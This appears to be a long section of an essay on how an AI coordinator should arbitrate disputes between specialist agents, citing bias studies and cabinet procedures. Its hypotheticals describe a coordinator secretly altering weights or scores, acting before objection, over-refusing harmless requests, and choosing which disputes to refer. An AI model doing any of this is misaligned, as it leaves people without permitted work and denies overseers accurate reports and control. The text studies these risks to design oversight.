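| Introvert | Extravert | 76% | 12% | 12% |

*Answers labelled as compromises, by the role they favoured.*

The size of this hidden lean is uncertain because it depends on which model labels the answers. When Lee and colleagues had GLM-5.2 relabel them, the share of compromises labelled off centre rose from 35% to 54%. The two labellers produced similar figures for how often models took a side (47% and 45%) and how often they compromised (29% and 30%).

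The way the prompt combined the roles affected the models' responses far more than small changes in wording did. The three ways of combining the roles differed by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.032 for simple paraphrases, on a scale from 0 (identical response patterns) to 1 (no overlap). Describing the roles separately led models to answer for each in turn, while merging their traits into one description led them to take a side more often. A developer may therefore get more balanced rulings by listing the specialists' mandates separately than by blending them into a description of the coordinator's character.

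The order of the roles made little difference on average but mattered in some pairs. For the buyer and seller, answers were 0.83 points closer to the buyer's end of the scale when the buyer came first.

These percentages may not apply to a capable coordinator working on a long task, since the study used weaker models and single questions. The study also can't separate a model's own leaning from the effect of a more forceful role description. But newer models also tend to choose without asking. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus choose one of five options for two people. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating and another was best for the less satisfied person. In one case, the two people rated option C at 1 and 9, and both rated option D at 4, so C had the higher total but D had the higher minimum.

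| Who should decide how to combine the ratings | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| Not stated | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The users, whom the model should consult | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of the main cases in which the model picked an option.*

When the users kept the decision, the models almost always explained which option each approach would select and asked which approach to use. But the instruction caused some unnecessary questions. Even when both people had the same favourite, Qwen failed to recommend it in 17.2% of cases.

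All three models applied either rule perfectly when Du told them which to use. Without that instruction, their choices varied widely. On invented ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its answers and Claude in 43.9%. On real film ratings, GPT did so in 55.6%. Repeating the same prompt changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. If a company leaves the rule to the coordinator, the result therefore depends on the model, the material and, to some extent, chance. Telling the coordinator that the company decides between goals takes almost no effort and seems to work well, at least in short, simple disputes.

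### Values that models bring with them

Different models have different leanings, so a company cannot learn one set and correct for it in every model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a trade-off between two values, and compared the answers of 12 models. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

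In the cases with the most disagreement, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than other models did. OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and the careful use of resources, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. Some values did not vary consistently by company. For example, some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as another.

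Most of these models are now old, and the researchers chose the cases because the models disagreed. The results do not show that a Claude coordinator would side with the security specialist or that an OpenAI model would favour lower costs. But replacing the coordinator's model could change close rulings even if the company's priorities stayed the same, so the company should rerun some past disputes before it switches.

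A model's stated values may not predict how it will resolve a conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their answers to concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, tradition and concern for people close at hand carried more weight for all ten models, while conformity carried less for nine.

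The ranking changed again when the researchers told the models that delay would cause a systemic failure and forbade compromise. All ten gave more weight to security, which in this study meant safety, harmony and stability. A coordinator might therefore favour caution more in an emergency than in tests without such pressure. Developers testing for its priorities should include cases with a tight deadline.

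A clear instruction can override these leanings. In the same study, the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let one named value govern everything they did. That value came first in all 20 tests, including those for power and pleasure, which both models ranked at or near the bottom without the instruction. This is encouraging for a company with one overriding priority, but it is weaker evidence that a model can follow subtler instructions, such as counting security twice as much as sales.

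A coordinator can also favour a position because more agents support it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a moderator had to choose between two repair plans. Non-technical analysts, who were the majority, supported one plan, and software engineers supported the other, which was technically correct. In every version of the experiment, the moderator sometimes sided with the majority, even when its own instructions favoured the engineers' plan. Adding specialists to one side could therefore change a ruling even if the coordinator's rule doesn't count votes.

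### Favouring models of the same family

If the specialists run on different companies' models, the coordinator may favour those most like itself. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. One model from each family judged pairs of answers, none of which it had written.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favoured their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge's preference for Qwen answers would not be enough to show bias, because those answers might have been better. Qwen answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge, but an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. All four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the others, with a gap ranging from 3.4 percentage points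 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Familiar wording may explain much of the preference. Judges found text from their own model family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the specialists' names will not remove the preference. The submission form described earlier may help, because specialists fill it in with sourced facts and forecasts instead of writing a persuasive essay.

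The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. Swapping them reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, so any test of a coordinator should include such swaps.

The models in that study are several generations old, but *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six more recent judges favoured their own answers. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average preference close to zero. An earlier study found that Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers but marked down its own medical ones, so an average near zero may result from opposite biases in different subjects cancelling out.

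A coordinator can also favour some agents earlier, when it chooses which one to ask. In *DecisionBench* (2026), Gao, Wang and colleagues let 11 models from seven companies pass parts of a task to one another. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as random selection would. The ratio was 1.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.48 for Gemini-3-Flash. Anthropic's models showed no clear preference, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose other Google models less often than chance (0.70).

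The GPT-5.5 figure comes from only 52 delegations. Random selection is also a crude baseline, since another model from the same company might be the best one for the job. But when the models knew only the other models' names, they chose the one with the best record in the relevant skill just 14.2% of the time. It is safer for the mandates to specify which specialist handles which question than for the coordinator to choose.

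### Honest brokers and advocates

The US national security adviser is a human coordinator who faces many of the same temptations. The adviser manages the advice the president receives from the State and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Heritage Foundation's *Memo to a New President* gives the adviser the job of deciding which issues deserve the president's attention, which is a broad form of agenda power. Burke (2024) notes in *The National Security Advisor and Staff* that in some administrations the adviser has largely taken over foreign policy, with minimal input from the departments.

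Alexander George wanted this official to be a "custodian" of the debate, who makes sure that the president hears every serious option. But a custodian who also argues for a policy has a reason to cut the debate short. John Burke, a political scientist who has studied advisers from the 1950s onward, cites Dwight Eisenhower's aides as successful brokers. Their papers for the president often set out the departments' disagreements side by side instead of blending them into one recommendation. Later advisers also argued for policies, spoke in public and ran operations.

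Henry Kissinger, who advised Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, is the best-known advocate. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes him as a powerful strategist who often bypassed traditional channels. It also quotes Sandy Berger, Bill Clinton's adviser, who said that colleagues must see the adviser as "an honest representative of their viewpoint" or the system breaks down.

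The Iran-Contra affair shows what can happen when a coordinating staff carries out policy itself. In the mid-1980s, members of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff helped sell arms secretly to Iran and sent some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. The Tower Commission, a review board led by the former senator John Tower, recommended that the national security adviser concentrate on "advice and management, not implementation and execution", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Tower Commission Report*. The equivalent for an AI system is to separate the power to rule on a release date from the power to publish the software, because a coordinator with both could carry out a ruling before anyone had time to object.

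A coordinator may sometimes be able to act as both broker and advocate. FPRI's *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy* (2014), from a foreign-policy think tank, examines how Stephen Hadley managed George W. Bush's review of the Iraq war. It concludes that Hadley was an honest broker who improved the process while also promoting alternative policy ideas. He could do both mainly because colleagues accepted him as a credible agent of the president. One successful case can't show how often this works, but it suggests that a coordinator can safely contribute ideas if the principal's priorities still decide between them. For example, a coordinator could propose option D (the two-week delay with the riskiest feature switched off), provided it can't remove the specialists' options or change the weights.

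A secretary of state who feels misrepresented by the adviser can go to the president in person, but a specialist agent usually has no way to bypass the coordinator, so the company has to create one. It could let each specialist attach a short correction to the coordinator's report and prevent the coordinator from editing that correction.

### Summaries and minutes

Small changes of wording can alter what a decision-maker believes, as reporting of another Tower Commission criticism illustrates. Members of the National Security Council staff had helped to prepare a May 1985 intelligence report on Iran, which included a hint that the United States should encourage its allies to provide the country with arms. Fuller (1987), in *Tower Commission Recommendation Page V-6*, an internal intelligence memo, quotes the commission as saying that it was a matter for concern "if" the staff's strong views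 had been allowed to influence the report. The Los Angeles Times left out the "if" and presented the concern as a finding, writing that the views "were allowed to influence the intelligence judgments".

A coordinator could make the same mistake by shortening "an attack is likely if the new payment feature ships" to "an attack is likely". That would strengthen the case for the eight-week delay and hide the reason for option D, which switches the feature off.

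Summaries can also underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who thought their own view was in the minority. Models also pay uneven attention to different parts of a long text. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that a speaker in a parliamentary debate may get less space because of when they spoke.

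Readers may not notice such distortions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that people in a 2024 experiment perceived an AI mediator's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. The statements may have been more impartial, but a summary can also seem fair to readers who don't know what it left out. The company should therefore be able to compare the summary with the specialists' original entries.

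Whoever writes cabinet minutes has similar power. In Britain, the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, is responsible for the minutes, and departments rely on them to know what the cabinet has decided. If ministers leave a meeting with different ideas of what they agreed, the wording of the minutes can settle the matter.

Minutes can also omit a dissent. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, resigned in January 1986 during a dispute over how to rescue Westland, a helicopter maker. In his resignation statement, he said he had asked the cabinet secretary to record his protest about a cancelled meeting. By his account, the minutes at first left out the discussion, and a later correction still did not include the protest. An AI coordinator's record may have more influence than those minutes, because agents that join later may have no other account of the dispute.

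### The objection that no ruling is neutral

Any release date will favour some goals over others. Refusing to choose favours whichever goal does best under the fallback, and equal weights favour the side with more specialists. The coordinator therefore has no neutral position to take, which may make it seem pointless to ask it to keep its own priorities out. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues similarly write that in complex ethical trade-offs "a truly neutral position may not exist". In one of their examples, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer emphasised fairness and another's emphasised the market, and both answers were defensible.

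The objection is right that the ruling is not neutral between sales and security, but the coordinator can still be faithful to the company if its reason for the ruling comes from the company. If D wins under weights that the company approved, anyone with the same facts, options and weights can repeat the calculation, get D, and trace the ruling to a priority the company authorised. A coordinator that prefers C would have to change a weight, a fact or the shortlist to get it, and the company can look for each of these changes.

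A stated priority keeps the coordinator's own priorities out only if it is specific enough to exclude some options. "Put customers first" could justify shipping now, because customers want the new version, or waiting eight weeks to protect their data. A coordinator could therefore pick whichever date it prefers and cite the phrase as its reason.

Even detailed instructions leave room for interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used three models to judge whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each pair of judges agreed on only about 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that omitted evolution and climate change. One judge accepted a model's proposed curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another considered it inaccurate because of the omissions.

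Some rulings are therefore more traceable than others. The coordinator has little discretion when it applies numerical weights to a fixed shortlist, but a general principle may leave almost the whole decision to its judgment. When it relies on a general principle, the coordinator should state its interpretation and name the option that would have won under another reasonable reading. If the company disagrees with the interpretation, it can then correct the principle as well as the ruling.

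### When the company has set no priority

Even without an authorised priority, the coordinator can check the facts, look for new options and remove any option that is worse than another for at least one mandate and better for none. It can also work out how much the missing priority matters.

Suppose the company has ruled out shipping now but has never compared security with its other goals. As calculated earlier, if sales and cost have equal weights, option D wins as long as security's weight is between 0.4 and 2.25 times theirs. That means giving up between $200,000 and $1.125 million of revenue to avoid one serious fault. The coordinator can ask whether the amount the company would give up falls in that range. If it does, D is the right choice. A lower amount favours B, and a higher one favours C.

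Past decisions may suggest an answer, but they are weaker evidence than an instruction. If the company delayed its last two releases to repair serious faults, it may care a great deal about security, or those faults may have been worse than the current one. The coordinator should present any such conclusion as a guess and give the evidence for it.

When nobody can answer before a decision is due, a sensible temporary choice is the one easiest to undo, such as keeping a doubtful feature switched off. However, preferring reversible choices is itself a priority, and it often favours caution, so the company should approve it in advance as a rule for emergencies instead of leaving the coordinator to adopt it.

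### Whether a coordinator may refuse

An authorised priority can be wrong. Suppose thieves have used a fault in the old version to steal customers' data, and the company tells the coordinator to put sales first and hide the theft from customers. A ruling that followed this instruction would be traceable, but it would seriously harm customers, who had no say in it. The company has the right to rank its own goals, but not to deceive its customers.

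A general permission to refuse would create another problem, because the coordinator's ethical judgement also comes from its training. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that models refused requests for a synthetic biology study plan and for a routine piece of code in the programming language Rust, the second apparently because it used the language's technical term "unsafe". A coordinator that refused every early release as unethical would be imposing its own priority, and the fallback would take effect each time.

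It seems best for a coordinator to refuse only when the wrong is serious and fairly clear, such as breaking the law or endangering people who have not accepted the risk. British government offers a useful model for ordinary disagreements. If a department's top official thinks a minister's spending plan is poor value, the official can ask for a written direction and then carry out the plan. The minister still decides, and the decision is recorded as the minister's. A coordinator that considers two weeks of repairs unwise could likewise state its objection, ask for confirmation and then apply the company's weights.

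When the coordinator does refuse an instruction, it should say so, give its reason and leave the options, scores and record unchanged. It should not pretend that its preferred date won under the company's rule, or obstruct the people who take over the decision. Humans can examine an open refusal and overrule it if it is mistaken, but they might take a secretly altered score for an ordinary ruling. The company also needs to decide in advance who will receive a refusal, because the manager who gave the instruction may be the wrong person to review it.

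## Referring disputes upward and recording the ruling

Refusals should be rare. More often, a coordinator will face a dispute that it could rule on but should pass to a human, because nobody has given it the authority to decide or because a mistake would be too serious. The company should define these cases in advance, because a coordinator that chose which disputes to refer could keep the ones in which it had a preference.

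### What the coordinator may settle and what it must refer

| Reason to refer | Test | In the release case |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No authorised priority | Do the company's ranking, limits or weights fail to select an option? | No, because the company has approved equal weights |
| Irreversible harm | Could the next step do serious damage that nobody can undo? | Not while engineers repair faults, but yes at publication |
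| Near-tie | Could a small error change the result, and do the options differ greatly for some mandate? | No, because option D leads by 15 points |
| Veto | Does anyone contest a veto, or have vetoes removed every option? | No, because security vetoes option A and nobody objects |
| The coordinator's own powers | Is the dispute about what the coordinator may do? | Only if, say, sales denies that the coordinator may propose option D |

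If two release dates score almost the same for every mandate, the choice hardly matters and an approved tie-break will do. A near-tie deserves a human's attention when the totals are similar but the scores for individual mandates differ widely. Under equal weights, shipping now scored 170 and the plain two-week delay scored 165, so one fewer serious fault in the delayed version would have produced a tie. Yet the two options were 45 points apart on security. Option D, the two-week delay with the riskiest feature switched off, has a safer lead. The plain delay would match its score only if Security's forecast for option D rose from four serious faults to seven.

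Irreversibility also needs a threshold, since even an hour used on the test server can't be recovered. The company could list the harms that count, such as the theft of customers' data. The coordinator can then choose option D today and let the repairs begin, and a human can approve publication two weeks later.

A veto should take effect as soon as a specialist invokes it, because a veto that the coordinator can override is only advice. The coordinator may check that the fault is on the company's list. If sales and security disagree about that, the company should decide, since it owns the list. The company should also decide any dispute over the coordinator's powers, so that the coordinator doesn't judge its own case.

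Software can apply several of these tests without the coordinating model, and can open a referral when it detects a missing weight, a narrow margin or a contested veto.

### The German ladder

German federal ministries refer disputes upward in steps:

1. Officials try to agree on a draft that every affected ministry can sign.
2. State secretaries, who rank just below ministers, discuss disagreements at regular meetings with the chancellor's staff.
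3. The ministers try to reach agreement in person. Until they have tried, the dispute may not go to the cabinet.
4. The chancellor may first call the ministers concerned to a meeting and chair it.
5. The cabinet decides by majority vote, and the chair's vote breaks a tie.

The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia (2019) also requires its ministers to try to settle a dispute personally before they take it to the state cabinet. This keeps them from referring disputes they could have settled quickly themselves. The two rounds of proposals described earlier are the equivalent for AI specialists.

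Disputes over responsibility follow the same route. A legal note from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, quotes the rule that the chancellor sets ministers' portfolios in outline and the cabinet decides disagreements where portfolios overlap. Likewise, a coordinator that helps write mandates should not be the only judge of their boundaries.

The cabinet can decide by circulating papers instead of meeting, but according to a later Bundestag note, the Constitutional Court requires written consent and does not accept silence as agreement. European Commission departments, however, are taken to agree if they miss a deadline. Requiring written consent suits decisions that no higher authority will check.

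Unlike these steps, the chancellor's policy guidelines bind ministers before any dispute arises. Ministers who are unsure what a guideline requires have to ask the chancellor. Similarly, a coordinator that finds an authorised priority ambiguous should ask whoever set it.

A minister can still bypass this process. When German ministries disagree, they are supposed to have Germany abstain in EU votes. In November 2017, however, the agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, had Germany vote in Brussels to renew the licence for the weedkiller glyphosate, although the environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, objected. According to press reports cited in the first Bundestag note, the cabinet had not decided to approve the weedkiller. Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked Schmidt, but the vote stood and the EU renewed the licence for five years. Requiring disputes to go upward offers little protection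 if one party can first do something irreversible. For AI agents, software can withhold permission to publish until somebody has ruled on the dispute.

### British committees and American regulators

Britain settles most disputes between departments below the full cabinet. Under its Ministerial Code, the cabinet and its committees mainly handle questions important enough to involve the whole government's responsibility and unresolved arguments between departments. Ministers can usually decide alone on matters wholly within their own department.

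A minister who needs agreement normally writes to the chair of the relevant committee and copies in its members. They reply in writing, and the chair clears the proposal, clears it with conditions, or calls a meeting if the letters do not resolve the matter. A committee's decision binds the government just as a cabinet decision does. The centre of government is involved well before then. Sustainable Governance Indicators describes how the Cabinet Office intensely scrutinises departments' policies and the Treasury controls their costs.

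Under collective responsibility, ministers may argue freely in private, but once a decision is made they must support it in public or resign. They have to carry out the decision and keep their disagreement confidential, whereas specialist agents need only carry out the decision. A cabinet hides its divisions partly to protect its standing with parliament and voters, but a company gains nothing if its security agent conceals an objection from the people in charge.

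The United States has a written procedure for conflicts over regulations. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, which normally has up to 90 days to review them. If the office returns a draft for more work, it must state in writing which provision of the order it relies on.

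Under Section 7, disagreements that the head of the reviewing office cannot resolve go to the president, or to the vice president if the president asks. Only the budget director, the head of the agency issuing the rule, or the head of another agency with a significant interest in it can refer a disagreement, which excludes companies and campaign groups. The vice president has 60 days to develop recommendations, and the agency and the reviewing office are then told of the decision. George W. Bush gave the vice president's role to the White House chief of staff in 2002, and Barack Obama restored the original arrangement in 2009.

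The section also covers conflicts between an agency and the budget office itself. The reviewing office is then a party to the dispute, so someone above both sides decides. A company needs the same arrangement when a specialist disputes its coordinator's powers.

### What a ruling from the top can repair

In the autumn of 2022, Germany was short of Russian gas and its last three nuclear plants were due to close at the end of the year. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, wanted to keep two of them available as a reserve until the spring. Christian Lindner, the finance minister from the pro-business Free Democrats, wanted all three to run into 2024. Klatt recounts in *Lessons from Germany's political power struggles* that Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the dispute by invoking the guideline power. In a letter of 17 October, Scholz told the ministers to prepare a law that would keep all three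 plants running until 15 April 2023 at the latest. Parliament passed the law in November, and the plants closed on 15 April.

The ruling gave Lindner a third plant and Habeck a firm end date. It worked because the question was narrow, the chancellor could choose a point between the two positions, and both parties still preferred to stay in the coalition. Parliament also had to pass the law, so the letter would have achieved little if either party had withheld its votes.

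Shortly afterwards, Scholz pushed through a Chinese state-owned company's investment in a Hamburg port terminal against objections from six ministries, though on a smaller scale than first planned. The foreign ministry put its objection in a note for the cabinet record. Klatt takes both episodes as evidence of poor cooperation at lower levels. In a comparison of 41 countries, Germany ranked 30th for coordination between the chancellor's office and the ministries. Two episodes are limited evidence, but a company can draw a similar inference from its own records. If the same two specialists keep needing rulings, their mandates or resources may be at fault.

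The same coalition collapsed two years later. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer of €60 billion in borrowing rights to a climate fund, money that had helped each party pursue its own plans. By autumn 2024 the parties could not agree on the next year's budget. Chancellor Scholz wanted to suspend the constitutional limit on borrowing, but Lindner refused and demanded a change of economic policy. Scholz dismissed Lindner on 6 November, which broke up the coalition. Scholz lost a confidence vote in December, and Germany held an early election in February 2025.

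Scholz could not use the guideline power to settle this dispute, because suspending the borrowing limit takes a majority of all members of parliament, which he did not have without the Free Democrats. The parties also no longer agreed on the priorities he would have had to apply in a ruling.

A coordinator faces a similar limit. It can choose between release dates, but it can't fund both the repairs and the audit if the company lacks the money, or settle a priority on which the company's own managers disagree. Specialists that serve one company can't leave as the Free Democrats did, but if they serve several companies, any of those companies can withdraw its agent despite the coordinator's ruling.

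### Whose instructions count between agents

AI developers' own rules about authority affect what a coordinator can order its specialists to do. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the latest edition, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is faithfulness to human intent, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the section on it contains an updated "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

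The edition that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its system-level instructions, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context can override. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

If the coordinator receives a specialist's report as tool output, it should treat a line such as "delay the release" as information, not as an order. The authority of the coordinator's messages to the specialist depends on the role that the developer's application, not the model, assigns them. If the specialist's mandate is in a developer message and the coordinator writes as a user, the mandate outranks the coordinator's messages. This would stop the coordinator from deleting the security specialist's veto. The mandate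 should then also include an instruction to carry out valid rulings, or the specialist might ignore a ruling against its goal.

When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the 2025 edition tells the model to follow the one in the later message. This makes sense when a user has changed their mind. But if a company sends its coordinator the sales mandate in one message and the security mandate in the next, the security mandate could prevail merely because it came second. An explicit order of priority between the mandates avoids this.

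The 2025 edition also requires a model to have authorisation before it starts other agents, and to keep them within its own limits. If the user orders the model to stop, its agents must stop too. The limits should cover permitted goals, acceptable costs and the points at which the model must ask for approval, and they should expire after a set time. The edition also forbids models to pursue goals that do not follow from their instructions, which is close to a ban on a coordinator having its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that its models did not yet fully behave as the document intends.

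*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final statement of how it wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It does not fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models, so a company using one as a specialist should not assume that the same rules apply. The constitution lists three main kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users.

In the text that Anthropic published in January 2026, an AI agent can be an operator or a user, depending on its role in the conversation. A Claude model that directs subagents acts as their operator or user, and it receives their output as information, not instructions. The text also says that if an agent without authority passes on an approval, the recipient should treat it as a report that somebody approved. In the release case, if sales sends the message "the manager has agreed to publish", the deployment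 agent should therefore check with the manager.

Both companies' rules help agents work out who may instruct them, but they do not specify how much revenue a coordinator should give up to prevent one more serious fault. The coordinator still has to get that figure from the company it works for.

### The form of a ruling

A written ruling should let someone who was not involved see what the coordinator decided, repeat the calculation and find the authority behind it. In a 2000 discussion paper on coordination at the centre of government, OECD's *Government Coherence* (2000), officials are advised that contradictory policies are sometimes unavoidable, but that governments should adopt them deliberately and know what they cost. For the same reason, a ruling should name what each losing specialist gives up. Here is an example for the release:

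> The sales agent wants to release in two weeks and the security agent in eight. They agree on the test results. Security vetoed releasing now, and nobody contested the veto. Under the equal weights that the managing director approved on 2 March, the remaining options score 165 (two weeks), 155 (eight weeks) and 180 (two weeks, with the payment feature off until the audit ends). The third option therefore wins, as it would for any security weight between 0.4 and 2.25 times the others. Compared with its preferred option, sales loses an estimated $500,000 in first-year revenue. The chosen option also allows an estimated four serious faults that the full audit would have prevented. Security dissents: "Stolen data cannot be recovered, so the audit should come first." Repairs start today, and the release manager must approve publication. This ruling lapses at publication, or earlier if the company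 changes the weights or the fault forecast for the chosen option rises above six.

The security specialist writes its own dissent, and the coordinator cannot edit it. The limit is six faults because a forecast of seven would give the chosen option the same score as the plain two-week delay. The deadline is there because an agent that found the ruling months later might otherwise keep the payment feature off after the audit had ended.

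### Appeals and precedent

If appeals are unrestricted, an AI specialist that always pursues its mandate may appeal every time it loses, because appealing doesn't use up its time and goodwill as it does a minister's. Governments restrict even ministers' appeals. In 1967 the British prime minister Harold Wilson ruled that a minister could take a committee's decision to the full cabinet only with the agreement of the committee's chair.

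That rule would work poorly here because the coordinator could block appeals against itself. Restricting the grounds for appeal is better. A specialist could appeal once, within a day, and only if the coordinator used a wrong fact, left out a valid option, applied a priority the company had not approved or exceeded its powers. Software can recheck the arithmetic, and a human can judge the rest. A second copy of the coordinator's model is a weaker judge because it may share the first one's biases.

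German cabinet rules provide another way to handle especially serious objections. If the cabinet decides a question of financial importance against the finance minister's vote, the minister can formally object and force a second vote at a later meeting. The decision then stands only if a majority of all ministers supports it and the chancellor votes with that majority. A company could give its security specialist a similar right when customers' data is at risk, with a human making the second decision. While an appeal is pending, reversible work such as repairs can continue, but publication should wait.

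Past rulings can reduce disputes, because specialists that know how the coordinator decided a similar case have less reason to argue. But these rulings also let the coordinator make policy. For example, it might rule for a cautious date in a close case, cite that ruling in a clearer one, and then treat caution as the company's settled practice. Each step would have a source, even though no human had approved that priority.

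Only decisions that a human has made or confirmed should set a precedent. When the coordinator cites one, it should give the facts and reasons as well as the result, because a two-week delay last time is a poor guide if the last version had different faults. If the company answers a referral by saying it would give up $400,000 of revenue to prevent one serious fault, the coordinator can use that figure in later disputes. Precedents also need a review date, because the figure may be wrong once the company has more customers or better insurance.

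### The burden on human reviewers

The OECD paper warns that immediate problems can overwhelm strategic planning, which is why many governments try to keep the centre "above the fray of lesser issues". It advises the centre not to micromanage ministries and to ensure that disputes reaching the head of government are clearly defined, with the interests at stake identified. The paper offers advice rather than data. The centre can also pay too little attention. In South Korea, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators, the president's office keeps conflicts between ministries from doing much damage in high-priority fields, but ministries often fail to coordinate in fields that the president neglects. A busy centre that stays out of small disputes therefore still needs a way to get them settled.

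In a system of AI agents, the human above the coordinator has the least attention to spare. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of multi-agent systems. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each referral and so can handle 32 in an eight-hour day. If the agents have 1,000 disputes a day, the coordinator can refer at most 3.2% of them without creating a backlog.

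A simple calculation can help decide which to send. Referring a dispute is worthwhile if

pqL > c

where p is the chance that the coordinator would choose wrongly, q is the chance that the reviewer would correct the mistake, L is the loss the mistake would cause, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. With p at 5%, q at 80%, L at $40,000 and c at $100, the review saves $1,600 on average and is easily worth its cost. If the possible loss is only $1,000, it saves $40 and is not.

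By the same formula, review is worth less when reviewers stop reading carefully. If q falls to 5% in the $40,000 case, the review barely covers its cost. OpenAI's 2025 rules warn that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions can train users to approve everything. Extra referrals can therefore make the important ones less safe.

Measured referral rates come mostly from simpler settings than this one. Models rarely ask which priority to apply without being told to. In the study by Lee and colleagues, they asked or declined to answer in only 2% of ordinary tasks. Du's instruction to leave the choice to the users largely fixed this, but it also made Qwen 3.6 Plus withhold a recommendation in 17.2% of cases where both people had the same favourite, which would be a needless referral here. Neither study had specialist agents or a human with a queue, so a company would have to measure how often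 its own coordinator refers disputes needlessly and how often it fails to refer those it should.

Each referral should give the reviewer every valid option, the scores, the dissent and the exact question to answer. Reviewers would be less likely to approve the coordinator's preferred option automatically if they saw it only after making an initial choice. The referral also needs a deadline and an approved fallback. For the release, the engineers could keep repairing faults and the old version could stay on sale until the release manager replies.

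## Testing a coordinator for partiality

A coordinator is partial if its rulings depart from the company's authorised priorities and the departures tend to favour one side. If its errors fall equally on both sides, it is unreliable but not partial. Its rulings should be compared with the company's priorities rather than with an even split between specialists. If security should win 150 of 200 disputes under the company's weights but the coordinator rules for security in only 120, it is favouring sales, even though security still wins most disputes.

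A single ruling seldom reveals partiality, because it may look reasonable on its own. A tester can change one feature of a dispute, run it again, and check whether the ruling changes when it should. In the release case, three options remain: B (a two-week delay), C (an eight-week delay) and D (a two-week delay with the riskiest feature switched off). D ranks first under equal weights.

| What the tester changes | Correct ruling afterwards |
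| :- | :- |
| The names "sales" and "security", leaving the evidence and scores as they are | Still D |
| The order of the specialists' submissions | Still D |
| The wording, with the same facts | Still D |
| The model behind the security specialist, with the same forecasts | Still D |
| The list of options, by removing C | Still D |
| Security's weight, from 1 to 3 | C |
| A fact the ruling relies on: serious faults under D rise from four to nine | B |

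A coordinator that always chose D would pass the first five tests, so the last two are essential. The tester should start from the specialists' original submissions so the test also covers the coordinator's shortlisting and summarising.

Models also change their answers when nothing has changed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this when they tested models that judge which of two answers is better. They sent every original prompt twice and calculated

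excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by repetition

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when it received the same prompt again. If swapping the submissions changed 12% of its verdicts, the swap would account for only about 3 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues called such an excess a bias only if it was clearly above 5 points. A company may want a lower limit where mistakes are dangerous.

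### Swapping names

Under equal weights, D's total is 180 whichever agent supplied which score, so exchanging the agents' names should not change the ruling. If the weights differ, each weight moves with its agent's name, and the tester has to work out the new correct ruling. The evidence can also reveal which agent wrote it, since a sales agent is unlikely to submit a report on security faults. The test therefore works better with disputes over something either specialist might want, such as the use of two engineers for a week.

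Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether model names influenced coding agents that had to pick the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but a file attributed them at random to four different models, so an impartial agent would be expected to choose each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. On more general questions, the researchers told agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment. This removed the effect of the labels for the Claude agent but not for one running on GPT-5.4. Telling the agents exactly which columns to load removed it for both. A company that finds this kind of bias should therefore hide the model names from the coordinator rather than ask it to be fair.

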